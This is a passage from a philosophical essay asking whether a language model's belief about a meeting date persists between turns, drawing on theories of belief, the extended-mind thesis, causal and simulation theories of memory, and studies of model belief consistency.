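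Birch could make his strongest objection here. He compares chatbot characters to Frodo Baggins, about whom readers can also make good predictions. The comparison is weak in one respect, since nobody can ask Frodo a question and get an answer that depends on it. But the Dungeons and Dragons case shows that a predictable character may be only a performance. Someone who thinks a language model predicts what a helpful assistant would write next can explain the plan for Wednesday without attributing a mind to the assistant. Keeling and Street would have to show that this explanation gives worse predictions than theirs, and they present their view only as plausible. They also leave aside whether Dennett is right that having beliefs consists only of useful patterns of this kind.

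The glider also supports Birch in one way. Each stage of a glider comes from the stage before, so switching off one of its cells changes the later stages. A state that the network rebuilds from the text doesn't depend on the previous state in that way. If the pattern persists over a two-hour break, it persists in the conversation record.

### A series of states without a subject

Some writers would go further than Birch and doubt that there is a definite subject at all. On the "simulator" view, a language model can produce any number of characters but is not itself any of them. Congdon points out that if a user tells the model to act as a villain, its apparent values reverse at once, and if the user tells it to act as a Python interpreter, the assistant seems to vanish. He takes this as a reason to talk about what the model predicts instead of what it believes.

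The example works better for values than for facts. A model told to plan the week as a villain will probably still put the meeting on Thursday, because the villain needs to know when it is. But a persona can affect how a model represents facts too. Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Lampinen and colleagues, who found a direction in the residual stream that encodes whether the model represents a claim as true or false, and that it depends on the persona the model has adopted. If the user asks the model to play a colleague who missed the announcement, it might represent "the meeting is on Thursday" as false during the role and as true again afterwards. The attention keys and values at the original word would stay the same. Whether the belief lasted would then depend on whether it belonged to the model or to the character.

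Birch expects users to go on feeling that someone is there, and he wants to stop them from inferring that this someone is conscious. *On Birch's "AI Consciousness"*, a reply published on Substack, argues that people can resist this illusion as well as the inference, and that the illusion could harm users even if they never draw the inference. The reply disagrees with Birch about how to protect users, but it does not defend the interlocutor, and its objections would leave his four premises as they are.

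*Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) takes a different approach, based on Ludwig Wittgenstein's philosophy. It recommends describing how people use a word like "mind" instead of asking what the word really refers to, and it treats that description as complete. For the meeting, this would mean describing what the servers keep, when the network recomputes it, and when people would naturally say that the assistant "still thinks it's on Thursday". Most users would say so after lunch, whether or not the cache had expired. Birch would object that they might all be under the same illusion. But to call it an illusion, he has to assume a further fact about who was there between the messages, and this approach gives him no reason to expect one.

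## Whether a text record can hold a standing belief

A woman who knows the date of a meeting still knows it while she is asleep, since she would give the right date if someone woke her and asked. The strongest case for saying that the model's belief persists treats an idle conversation in the same way. It has four premises:

1. A standing belief is a disposition. To believe that the meeting is on Thursday is to be ready to answer, plan and reason as if it were.
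2. From turn 2 onwards, the token record and the weights together make the model ready to do this.
3. A disposition lasts as long as its basis does, even when nothing triggers it. Salt in a sealed jar is soluble although no water ever reaches it.
4. The record and the weights stay in place between turns, whether or not the server keeps the cache and whether or not a forward pass is running.

It follows that the model believes the meeting is on Thursday throughout turns 3 to 39 and during the two-hour lunch break. The argument requires only a lasting basis for the belief, so it still holds if the network has to recompute its keys and values, or if another machine recomputes them.

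One can question whether the text is part of the disposition's basis or only its trigger. When salt dissolves, its crystal structure is the basis and water is the trigger. The text seems more like the water, because the same weights would produce "Thursday" from a text that put the meeting on Thursday and "Friday" from one that put it on Friday. Someone who identifies the believer with the weights can say that between turns there is only a general readiness to accept what users report about their own meetings, which includes nothing about Thursday. The argument works better if the believer is a virtual instance or one of Chalmers's threads, because the history of the conversation is then part of the believer and the text can be part of the basis.

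### Retrieving a belief or forming one

Robert Audi's "Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe" (1994) distinguishes beliefs a person already has from beliefs she is only ready to form, which is a problem for this argument. Most people will say at once that 7,412 is greater than 6,380, although they have never compared them. Before being asked, they had only what Audi calls a disposition to believe it, and they form the belief on the spot. Someone who learned at school that water boils at 100 degrees has a dispositional belief, Audi's term for a standing one, and retrieves it from memory. Both answers can be equally quick and confident, so readiness to answer doesn't show which of the two a person had. Memory also gives people the potential to think many things they have never thought. Frise's *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs* (2018) points out that if this potential were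 enough for belief, people would already believe all of those things, which is absurd.

Suppose the message at turn 2 waits ten seconds on a busy server before the network processes it. The sentence about Thursday is already in the token record and the weights are in place, so the model's next reply would treat Thursday as the date. The four premises therefore imply that the model already believes Thursday is the date, though it hasn't processed the message. If the user had attached a 300-page report, they would imply that it believed the report's contents too. It seems much more accurate to say that during those ten seconds the model is only ready to form these beliefs.

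After the lunch break, with the cache gone, the situation is very similar to when the message was waiting. The sentence is in the record, the weights are in place, and the network has to process the text from the start. At the word "Thursday" it will repeat its first computation. If the model had only a disposition to believe while the message was waiting, it is hard to see why it should have more than that at one o'clock. While the cache lasts, however, the network has already computed that Thursday is the new date, and attention retrieves the result, which is much closer to what Audi means by a dispositional belief.

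We usually assume that a person's belief stays in place between uses. Frise gives the example of a phone in your pocket. It is simpler to suppose that you believed all along that the phone was there than that your belief vanished and formed again an hour later. Frise challenges this assumption for people, and it is even weaker for the model, because engineers know that the server deleted the keys and values and that the network computed new ones.

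Someone who thinks the belief persists could answer that the text is the model's memory, and that the model retrieves the belief by processing the text again. Whether this is plausible depends on what must remain between uses for a belief to persist.

### Facts that the weights hold

A language model can say in a new conversation that Canberra is the capital of Australia, without being given any text that says so. This fact passes Audi's test more easily than the date does. Training changed the weights in response to texts about Australia, and the change is still there when somebody asks.

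The network needs a forward pass to produce either "Canberra" or "Thursday", and people's brains also have to do some work to recall a fact. So the need for computation can't by itself rule out the date as a standing belief. The two cases differ in what earlier learning left behind. Once the cache is gone, the reply "Noted" is all that remains of the model's own processing at turn 2. The user's sentence remains too, but it was there before the model processed it.

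*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) discusses a language model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained a separate program to read the position from the model's activations, and it identified the contents of each square with an error rate of 1.7%. The weights contain whatever the model learned about how moves change the board, but nothing about any new game. If someone pauses a game and discards the activations, the list of moves still determines where every piece is, but nothing in the system represents the board until the network processes the list again. Likewise, after lunch the text still determines the date of the meeting, but nothing in the system represents that date until the network processes the text again.

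The belief about Canberra, if it is one, also differs in that every user's virtual instance has it, because the same weights serve every conversation. The belief about Thursday belongs to one conversation, and it disappears if the user deletes turn 2.

### What three theories of belief imply

Schwitzgebel (2002) argues in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* that believing something means fitting a "dispositional stereotype", the cluster of dispositions that people associate with that belief. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will tend to say so, look there when she wants one, infer that there is beer in the house, and feel surprised if the fridge is empty. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient, and people can match a stereotype to different degrees. When someone matches it only partly, it may be neither quite right nor quite wrong to say that she has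 the belief.

The model matches much of the stereotype for believing that the meeting is on Thursday. It would give the day, correct a user who wrote "Wednesday's meeting", and infer that the slides have to be ready by Wednesday night. It is far more doubtful that it would feel surprise if a calendar showed Tuesday. Unless the model has experiences of this kind, it has the belief at most in part on Schwitzgebel's account.

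The break over lunch is less of a problem. A person can keep a disposition while having an excuse for not acting on it. Schwitzgebel doesn't count it against Joe's belief about the beer if Joe fails to offer any beer because he has blacked out. A blackout is a narrow, temporary circumstance, and all of Joe's dispositions return afterwards. An idle conversation differs from a blackout in that it may get only a few minutes of computation in a week. But the model's dispositions also return together when the user writes again, so the same excuse seems to apply.

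Representationalists, probably the majority among philosophers of mind, think belief requires a stored representation with the right content. According to Schwitzgebel's entry on belief in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the representation must also, on this view, be ready for use in reasoning and in deciding what to do. Philosophers describe such a representation as being in the "belief box".

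The belief could be held in either the tokens or the cache. The tokens last longer, but they are just the user's words, and the network has to compute what they imply about this meeting. The cached keys and values contain the result of that computation in a form attention can use directly. This makes them the better candidate, but if they hold the belief, it lasts only as long as the cache, often a few minutes.

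Some philosophers object that written symbols can't be mental representations because, unlike brain states, they get their meaning from social convention. Token records would fail for the same reason. In *Memento's Revenge*, Andy Clark responds by imagining Martians whose brains store images of printed words and send them to the visual system when the Martians need to recall something. Clark thinks we would accept those images as part of the Martians' memory, and that stored symbols can qualify if they connect in the right way with states that have meaning of their own. A transformer that rebuilds its state from text is quite like one of these Martians. *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (Moore, 2023) defends representationalism by emphasising that beliefs can be stored in diverse formats, which gives a representationalist some room to include text.

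The text record and the cache also respond differently to an edit. In the encyclopedia entry, Schwitzgebel compares sentence-like representations with map-like ones. If a mapmaker moves a mountain, its distance from every town changes at once, but rewriting one sentence leaves the others unchanged. Suppose the user changes "Thursday" to "Friday" at turn 2. A reply at turn 20 that mentions "Thursday's meeting" keeps its old wording, as a separate sentence would. When the network recomputes the cache, the keys and values at every position after the edit can change together, which is more like the map.

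A representationalist can avoid choosing between the tokens and the cache by counting any system with the right dispositions as storing the right representation. *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (Schwitzgebel, 2022) argues that representationalism then no longer differs in substance from dispositionalism. If representationalists instead make a specific claim about how the mind stores its beliefs, that claim may turn out to be false. In the meeting example, the belief persists over lunch on the broad view, while a representationalist with a specific view has to identify either the tokens or the cache as the place where it is stored.

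Interpretationists judge whether a system has a belief by how well attributing that belief predicts what the system does. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, quote Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's definition, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when its actions are predictable enough on the assumption that it is rational and has them. We can predict the model's plan for the week well by assuming it believes the meeting is on Thursday. The model takes no actions during the break, so the theory that the belief lasted and the theory that it formed again at two o'clock make the same predictions. An interpretationist will probably choose the simpler description, that the model held the belief all along.

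This verdict applies to the virtual instance and not to the weights, since in another conversation the same weights may be used to plan around a meeting on Monday. Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence for internal representations in language models is strong, but they leave open whether the models' dispositions to act are stable enough to count as having beliefs in this sense.

### Sentences the model has rejected

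The token record also contains statements that the model doesn't accept. Suppose at turn 9 the user pastes a colleague's email saying "See you at Tuesday's meeting", then adds that the colleague hasn't heard about the change. The record now contains both the old day and the new one. Only other text in the record marks one as believed and the other as rejected, and somebody has to interpret that text. Jokes and requests to argue for something false can also add such statements.

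So the belief can't just be the sentence in the record. The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf makes a similar point about people in the discussion of *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*, an online post about memory and belief. He writes that people have many things in memory that they don't believe, and that a retrieved item counts as a belief only if the person endorses it.

The argument from dispositions still holds, because the weights determine how the model handles the two days. Given the whole record, it will plan for Thursday. Representationalists have a harder problem, even if they locate the belief in the cache. Causal masking prevents the user's correction from changing the keys and values already computed at "Tuesday". The network must either record the rejection at later positions or work it out when someone asks about the date. There may be no point in the stored state where the model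 has put "Thursday" in the belief box and taken "Tuesday" out.

### Otto's notebook

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) argues that a written record can hold a belief. In the paper's example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down useful information in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and goes there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she consulted her memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her.

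Clark and Chalmers don't think every written record holds somebody's beliefs. "The Extended Mind" lists four features that make Otto's case clear, and the user's sentence about Thursday shares only some of them. A summary the model wrote itself, for example when an application compacts the conversation, comes closer to Otto's case.

| Feature | Otto's entry | The user's sentence at turn 2 | A summary the model wrote |
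|---|---|---|---|
| He rarely acts without consulting it where it is relevant | Yes | Yes, the text affects every reply | Yes |
| It is available without difficulty | Yes | Yes, until someone deletes or shortens it | Yes |
| He endorses it automatically on retrieval | Yes | Usually, though the model may question it | Usually |
| It is there because he endorsed it earlier | Yes | No, the user put it there | Yes, if writing it counts as endorsing it |

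The case that a text record can hold a standing belief is weakest on endorsement. Clark contrasts Otto's trust in his notebook with the scrutiny people give to other people's opinions. For the model, the user's messages are another person's statements. It normally accepts them when they concern the user's own diary, but it should be more careful with a claim about medicine. A token record mixes the user's claims with the model's own replies, while Otto's notebook contains only what he chose to write.

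Critics of the notebook argument most often object that Otto has to read the entry first. Before he looks, he believes only that the address is in the notebook, and reading it gives him a new belief about the museum. Clark calls this the "Otto 2-step". He and Chalmers reply that one could also say Inga believes her memory contains the address, consults it, and only then believes that the museum is on 53rd Street. Nobody describes her that way, because the additional belief explains nothing. Otto uses his notebook as automatically as she uses her memory, so the additional belief is "one step too many" in his case too.

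Otto sees the page, whereas Inga just remembers. Clark and Chalmers think this difference hardly affects whether something is a belief, and they give the example of the robot in the film *The Terminator*, whose memories appear as text in its field of vision.

Gertler takes the objection further in *The Narrow Mind*. Otto walks to 53rd Street because he has read the entry and now actively believes that the museum is there. If his notebook said 51st Street and he misread it as 53rd, he would still walk to 53rd. Once we know what he actively believes, the notebook adds nothing to the explanation. The same is true of the transformer, since the last residual vector fixes the next-token probabilities, whatever text produced that vector. But Gertler accepts that this reasoning applies equally to standing beliefs in the brain, and concludes that only occurrent states are mental in the strict sense.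 Palermos proposes a similar view, "epistemic presentism", on which people believe things only in the present and have no dispositional beliefs.

If they are right, the model has no belief about Thursday during the lunch break, but neither does the user while she is thinking about something else. Clark and Chalmers call this position extreme, because it would reduce a person to a bundle of momentary states. It makes people's beliefs momentary too, so it can't support the claim that only the model's are.

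Gertler also imagines that Otto shares his notebook with a twin, Ingo, who trusts the entries as much as he does. If the notebook holds their beliefs, the two men share one belief, and Gertler thinks this conflicts with the special access people have to their own minds. Anyone who locates a model's belief in the text alone faces the same problem when two models process the same record. The argument from dispositions can avoid it, because each model's own weights are part of the basis of its dispositions.

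### A record that comes with every question

Otto has to remember that he has a notebook, decide to open it and find the right page, and he could set off without looking. A transformer can't skip the token record, because every pass draws on it, either directly or through the cache. The model can find the date without believing that it is written at turn 2, so the first step of the Otto 2-step has no counterpart. A model that keeps notes in a separate file is much more like Otto, because it has to issue a command to read the file and may fail to do so.

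The second step, forming a new belief by reading, is harder to dismiss. Clark and Chalmers ask whether someone believes the contents of the page in front of her before she reads it, and give no firm answer. We can easily check whether a person has taken in the contents of a letter by asking her the date it gives while it is still in its envelope. She may know if she has read it before, but otherwise she won't. This check doesn't work on a transformer, because the model receives the question together with the text. It will answer "Thursday" whether it already had the belief or formed it by reading the text, so its answer can't show which.

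Requiring that the model has already processed the sentence would exclude the message waiting in the queue. Clark and Chalmers consider letting history count in this way, as long as present features matter most. But two identical servers could have the same weights and the same record of 39 turns, where one processed the text before lunch and has since lost the cache, and the other has just received a copy and hasn't processed it yet. No difference in their present states could affect a reply. If only the first has a standing belief about Thursday, that is entirely because of its history. This is a strong reason to treat both as merely ready to form the belief, and to limit the clearest case of a standing belief to the time when the cache exists.

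A committed dispositionalist can instead accept that both servers have the belief, and even that the model believes a message it has not yet processed. This position is consistent, but it requires much less for belief than we require of people, who must read a letter before they can believe what it says.

### Whether one belief predicts many answers

This depends on the record and the weights producing a stable disposition. A model that gave the date as Thursday but booked the rehearsal for Friday would lack the pattern that dispositionalists and interpretationists look for.

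Smolin and Wilder tested for such a pattern in nine models. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, working out who is the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked for three judgements of probability, such as how likely the patient was to have the disease, and 13 decisions, such as whether to test the patient. Some prompts gave a probability above which the model should act, while others presented the same choice as a bet or specified how bad each kind of mistake would be.

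They then asked whether a single number *z* between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could account for all the outputs. In one version, the probability that the model decides to act is

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(\text{act}\mid z)=\alpha+\beta\,[\operatorname{logit}(z)-\operatorname{logit}(\tau)]$$

where *τ* is the threshold that the instructions imply and the logit is the logarithm of the odds. The constants *α* and *β* describe how the model turns a belief into a choice. With invented values of *α* = 0 and *β* = 3, a model that gives a patient a 20% chance of having the disease would order a test 11% of the time if the threshold were one in three, and 92% of the time if it were one in ten.

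Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, whose decisions often changed when the same choice was presented as a bet. For the best models, the answer to one direct question about the probability had over 90% of the predictive success of all the other answers combined.

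This is good evidence that a capable model's answers to different questions about the same text fit together, as the second premise requires. It is not evidence that anything lasted from one answer to the next. Each output was a response to a single prompt, and a model that formed its belief from scratch every time could score just as high because the same weights processed the same case. The cases also concerned uncertain questions rather than a date the user had plainly stated.

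In a further experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two of the models write five separate pieces of reasoning about each case, then asked for a probability several times after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from which piece of reasoning was in the model's context. Two virtual instances that start with the same facts can therefore come to hold different beliefs because they have written different things. The weights also contributed something common to all the answers, since answers that followed one piece of reasoning helped to predict those that followed another.

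### How far discussion changes a model's answers

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, found large changes in what models say after long conversations. They asked each model a question with no earlier context, let it hold a discussion or read some material, and asked again. In their notation, a belief shift is the change

$$p(y\mid x,\varnothing)\;\rightarrow\;p(y\mid x,c)$$

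where *x* is the question, *y* the answer and *c* the text that has built up in between. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and requests that raised safety issues, GPT-5's stated beliefs had shifted by 54.7%. The model had to choose between two opposing statements, so this figure reflects how often it changed sides. On a scale from 0 to 100, its agreement moved an average of 29.2 points away from its original position. When the other model used factual information to persuade it, the shift in its stated beliefs rose to 72.7%.

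Geng and colleagues compared GPT-5's answers with and without the discussion in the record, so their result doesn't mean that GPT-5 forgets half of what a user tells it. If the argument from dispositions is right, we should expect that changing the record can change the belief, because the record is part of the basis. In the meeting example, nobody argues about the date between turns 2 and 40, so the conditions without deliberate persuasion are a little closer to that case. In those conditions, GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 13.5% after it read long political texts and by 1.7% after it did its own research. Even these texts were relevant to the questions about political opinions, whereas catering and slides have nothing to do with the day of the meeting.

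The results are harder to reconcile with the idea that the weights hold a model's standing opinions. Before the debate, GPT-5 gave its answers without any supporting text, as it would if asked for the capital of Australia. Ten rounds of argument reversed many of those answers, although the weights hadn't changed. The weights may be better described as containing a tendency to give a certain opinion when there are no opposing arguments. People also change their minds under pressure, but they usually carry the new opinion into their next conversation, whereas the model starts again from the old one.

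Geng and colleagues also measured how the models behaved when they had to choose a tool or an action that implied a position. After the debates, GPT-5's behaviour shifted by 40.6%, less than its statements did. Claude 4 Sonnet's behaviour shifted by 40.0%, more than its statements, which shifted by 24.9%. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2008), Schwitzgebel discusses people who sincerely say that all races are equally intelligent but often act as if they thought otherwise. He thinks it is neither quite right nor quite wrong to say that they believe what they say. A model that changes what it says without changing what it does, or the reverse, would be in a similar state. Testing whether the belief about Thursday was stable in this sense would require checking at turn 40 both that the model names the right day and that it books the room for that day.

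## Human memory as reconstruction

Many psychologists and philosophers doubt that a person who learns the date of a meeting stores it in memory and takes it out again when she needs it. People who say that a model's rebuilt belief is a new one usually contrast the model with a person whose memory works this way. If people also rebuild what they remember, rebuilding alone can't show that the model's belief failed to last.

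The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* (2017) calls the two sides preservationists and generationists. Preservationists think that remembering is storing and retrieving information, and since Plato they have compared memory to wax tablets and other recording devices. Generationists think that a person constructs a representation of the past each time she remembers. Moderate versions of the two views are compatible, because stored information can supply the materials for construction. Ofengenden writes in *Repensar la memoria y la imaginación* that the constructive view has dominated for about thirty years, but that researchers still disagree about whether remembering requires a causal connection to the past event.

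### Bartlett's experiments with a folk tale

The Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett published the best-known evidence for construction in *Remembering* (1932). His participants read "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American folk tale, and wrote it out about 15 minutes later and again after weeks, months or years, without rereading the original. In the story, two young men go to a river to hunt seals and meet warriors in a canoe. One of them joins the warriors in a fight, hears that he has been wounded but doesn't feel sick, and decides that his companions are ghosts. He goes home, and at sunrise something black comes out of his mouth and he dies.

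The participants' versions became shorter and more conventional. Canoes became boats, and seal hunting became fishing. Some people left out the ghosts or gave the death a more familiar explanation. According to LibreTexts' *Sir Frederick Bartlett’s studies*, Bartlett thought people had trouble with such stories because the stories didn't fit their expectations of how a story should go. He also noticed that the general form of a person's first version tended to remain in later ones.

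Bartlett's experiments were loose by modern standards. The intervals between recalls varied from person to person, and he quoted examples instead of reporting averages. Several later attempts at partial replication failed. Bergman and Roediger, in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, followed his procedure more closely. They tested people after 15 minutes and one week, and tested those they could still find after six months. People recalled less each time, and a growing share of what they did recall was distorted.

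Recall doesn't always get worse with repetition, however. Wheeler and Roediger, in *Disparate Effects of Repeated Testing*, found that people tend to improve from one test to the next when the tests are close together and to forget when they are far apart. The improvement occurred even with "The War of the Ghosts". Someone who first recalls a detail of the story on the second attempt, without rereading it, has probably kept that detail since the first reading, so repeated recall is evidence of retention as well as construction.

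Unlike a person recalling a story, a transformer with the story in its token record can consult the original text every time. Compaction is closer to Bartlett's experiments. If an application repeatedly replaces the conversation with a summary and later summarises that summary, each version is built from the last. Bartlett also studied chains like this, giving one person's version to the next person to read. They generally lose more than repeated recall by one person, who can still draw on her own reading of the original.

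### Remembering an accident or learning of it again

Even if people construct their memories, the original experience may have to contribute something. C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher argued for this in "Remembering" (1966). Sutton and Windhorst (2009), in *Extended and Constructive Remembering*, set out the paper's three conditions for remembering something:

1. The person represents it now, within certain limits of accuracy.
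2. The person observed it or, if it was something private such as an itch, had it.
3. The past experience was "operative" in producing a state, or a series of states, that finally helps to produce the present representation.

A cause can be operative in this sense even if something else would have produced the same result without it.

Martin and Deutscher's case of Kent, which Álvarez quotes in *Remembering and relearning*, shows why the third condition needs tightening. Kent has an accident and describes it to his friend Gray. In a second accident, a blow to the head destroys Kent's memory of the whole period. Gray then repeats Kent's description to him. Kent eventually forgets this conversation but keeps the details, so he seems to remember the first accident. Martin and Deutscher say that he remembers only what Gray told him, even though his experience helped to cause his present account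 through Gray.

Kent lacks a memory trace, a state that an experience leaves in a person and that later helps to produce the recollection. Martin and Deutscher call this state a "structural analogue" of the event. Sutton and Windhorst explain that it needs at least as many features as there are details the person can report from the experience, but doesn't have to be a perfect copy.

The trace doesn't have to be inside the body. Martin and Deutscher imagine creatures who receive metal boxes at birth and can remember nothing without them. When connected to their boxes, the creatures remember as people do, without asking the boxes questions, so the boxes can hold genuine traces. Martin and Deutscher also imagine a student who inscribes chemistry formulas on his palm with a hot needle and feels the marks during an examination. Although the marks are part of his body, he remembers only what he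 inscribed, not what he read in the book.

### The transcript and the cache

Suppose at turn 20 the model worked out that the slides had to be ready by Wednesday night and said so in its reply. After lunch the cache is gone, and the network processes that reply again. This closely resembles Kent's case, because the model's earlier processing produced the information, an outside record carried it, and the model then read it again.

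The case of the meeting date is even further from remembering, because the sentence that the model reads at two o'clock came from the user, not from the model's earlier processing. Álvarez describes a similar case, adapted from the philosopher Sarah Robins. Pete rides a rollercoaster with Peggy and later loses all memory of it. Peggy tells him about the ride from her own point of view, and Pete eventually forgets that she told him. His account of the ride now comes from her experience rather than his own.

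The answer under the causal theory is different while the cache lasts. If the user replies within a few minutes, the keys and values from the network's first reading help to produce the plan. The server could have computed the same numbers from the text, but something can be a cause even when a substitute is available. The cache's location in a data centre doesn't matter either, given what Martin and Deutscher say about the metal boxes. The model therefore comes close to remembering the date at five past twelve and only relearns it at two, although it may write the same reply both times.

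The token record is a weak candidate for the model's equivalent of the metal box, because the creature's own experiences put the traces in its box, while the user typed the sentence about Thursday into the record. A summary written by the model is a better candidate, but it still resembles the marks on the student's palm if the model can report no more than the summary contains.

Deutscher later considered a version in which Kent's past starts to come back to him as he repeats what Gray has told him. Kent is on the verge of recalling far more than Gray told him, and Sutton and Windhorst agree that this would be remembering. A model that has only the text can draw only on that text and its general knowledge. But later cache entries can still contain information about the date after software has removed the message that gave it. A correct answer after that removal would be much better evidence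 of remembering than one given with the full transcript available.

The comparison has limits. Martin and Deutscher were mainly interested in memory of experienced events, and someone who thinks a model experiences nothing will say that it always fails their second condition. Also, the date of a meeting is a fact, and people can remember facts without recalling when they learned them. The *Memory* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an older "epistemic" theory that suits facts better, on which remembering something means having known it continuously since first learning it. But we can't use this theory to show that the model's belief lasted, because we would have to know that the belief lasted before we could say that the model remembered the date.

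### Whether a memory needs its own trace

A cached entry may match Martin and Deutscher's idea of a trace better than a human memory does. They thought each trace comes from one experience and lets a person remember only that event. Many researchers now think the brain stores memories in connections shaped by many experiences. The same pattern of connections among colleagues, talks, coffee and dinner might produce both a memory of a conference and a memory of a summer school.

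Álvarez argues that this creates a dilemma for causal theorists. If they accept that nobody can separate one experience's contribution from the rest, they can't require a trace from the remembered event, so they can't exclude people who relearned about it. If they insist on a separate trace, they have to give up the shared patterns. Langland-Hassan tries to save the theory in *Propping up the Causal Theory*. On Álvarez's account, the proposal is that a lasting belief or feeling about the event could provide the separate connection that the shared trace does not. Álvarez replies that it isn't clear that memory stores such beliefs.

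A transformer has both kinds of storage. Its weights resemble the shared patterns, since training on many texts shaped the same numbers. The cache has a separate entry for each position in the conversation. An engineer can remove the entry at "Thursday" and see how the output changes, although later entries may also contain information about the date. The trace that the causal theory requires is therefore easier to identify in the cache than in the brain.

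### Remembering as reliable imagination

Constructed memories create another problem for the causal theory. Sutton and Windhorst describe a witness who sees a green car in poor light and remembers it as blue. After someone tells her it was green, she comes to remember it as green. Her mistaken memory came from the experience in the way the theory requires, but the colour in her accurate memory came from another person.

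A causal theorist could allow some of a memory's content to come from sources other than the remembered event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that it is then hard to say how much must come from the event. The share could be large or small, and it isn't clear why a slight difference in it should determine whether a person remembers.

Kirk Michaelian's simulation theory (2016) drops the requirement that remembering an event draw on a trace of it. It holds that people use a single system to imagine possible future events and to represent past ones. They remember an event from their own past when this system works properly and reliably produces an accurate representation of it. The system draws on traces of earlier experiences, but these can come from other events. Supporters point to brain imaging that shows a large overlap between remembering the past and imagining the future.

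At first Michaelian still required the person to contribute at least some of the content, in order to exclude people like Kent, but he later dropped this condition. Álvarez thinks simulationists should now accept some relearning as remembering. A man might forget, in the normal way, an event from when he was three, hear about it from his parents, forget that they told him, and later describe it. If his memory system works properly and the description is accurate, the theory allows this to be a genuine memory.

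A transformer that rebuilds its state from an accurate record does so very reliably, so on this theory it would matter much less whether the cache was kept or rebuilt. But the theory makes rebuilding more like human memory by weakening the connection between remembering and persistence, so it helps the case for a lasting belief less than it may seem to. If remembering doesn't require a trace of the event, the model could remember the date at two o'clock even though nothing had held a belief about it over lunch.

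The two theories also differ on gaps in the record. Suppose a summary omits the date of the meeting but records that the rehearsal is the day before, on Wednesday. The model concludes that the meeting is on Thursday. Deutscher (2017), in *Memory*, sets out the view that we remember something only to the extent that we retain a structural analogue of some aspect of it, and otherwise imagine or infer it. On that view, the model has inferred the date rather than remembered it. A simulationist willing to apply the theory to a model could say that it remembers the date, if it usually gets such reconstructions right.

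Christopher McCarroll objected that Michaelian's theory allows people to remember events from before they were born. In *Radicalizing simulationism*, Michaelian conceded that the theory can't rule this out. Andonovski and Sutton (2024) argue in *Eliminating episodic memory* that, on some interpretations, theories with a single system for memory and imagination imply that memory of personal events isn't a real kind.

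### Errors that depend on what was kept

Sarah Robins argues in *Misremembering* (2016) that some mistakes depend on successful retention. Her main evidence is an experiment in which people study a list of related words, such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream". Many later report, wrongly, that the list included "sleep". Their general knowledge of how words go together contributes to the error, but so does the list they studied, since someone who had studied a list about fruit would be unlikely to make the same mistake.

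Robins calls this misremembering and distinguishes it from confabulation, in which the account is inaccurate and the person has kept nothing from the event. She argues that if successful and unsuccessful remembering come from the same imaginative process, it is hard to see how a simulationist could separate these errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a reply on Michaelian's behalf, that misremembering occurs when a reliable process happens to give a wrong result, while confabulation comes from an unreliable process.

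This reply classifies the errors, but it doesn't explain why people who studied the list report "sleep" rather than some other word. To explain that, the simulationist has to say that the process drew on information from the list. This is consistent with the theory, on which such information isn't necessary but may be used. So Robins's evidence doesn't refute simulationism, but it shows that retained information affects recall even when the result is wrong. In *When remembering gets it wrong*, Bensusan (2025) questions a different assumption, that an underlying mechanism which simply endures must explain how memory connects different times.

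A language model could make both kinds of mistake after compaction. If the summary mentions slides and a meeting room, and the model wrongly claims that the user asked for a projector, the surviving information has shaped the error. If the summary is missing and the model invents a conversation about a projector, it is confabulating.

### Minimal traces

In 2020, the philosopher Markus Werning agreed with Michaelian that a memory doesn't need stored content from the event, but he kept the requirement of a causal link between the two. On his view, an experience leaves a "minimal trace", a sparse remnant of brain activity that represents nothing by itself. The brain combines it with general knowledge to construct a representation of the event.

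Werning defends the causal link with an argument about probability. A memory system is reliable only if

$$\Pr(\text{the event happened much as represented}\mid\text{the person seems to remember it})>\rho$$

where the threshold *ρ* must be higher than the probability that the event happened that way regardless of what anyone remembers. Suppose a meeting is equally likely to be on any of five weekdays. A memory with no connection to the actual day would be right 20% of the time, no better than a guess. If people's memories are right 95% of the time, something has to explain the match. A principle from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach says that when two things go together more often than chance, one causes the other or they have a common cause. Werning concludes that reliable memory requires a direct or indirect causal link to the event.

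This is a good argument for some link to the event, but the link could pass through another person. Gray's account is connected to Kent's accident, and the user's message is connected to the change of date. Álvarez argues that Werning's theory also allows some relearning, if hearing about someone else's experience can sometimes produce a minimal trace.

Righetti, Fayyaz and colleagues, in *From Minimal Traces to Scenarios of the Past*, tested whether minimal traces could work in a neural network. Their system compressed images of two-digit numbers into codes, then deleted a random share of each code to leave a trace. A transformer filled in the missing parts, and another network turned the completed code back into an image. The transformer plays the role that general knowledge plays in Werning's theory, though it isn't a language model.

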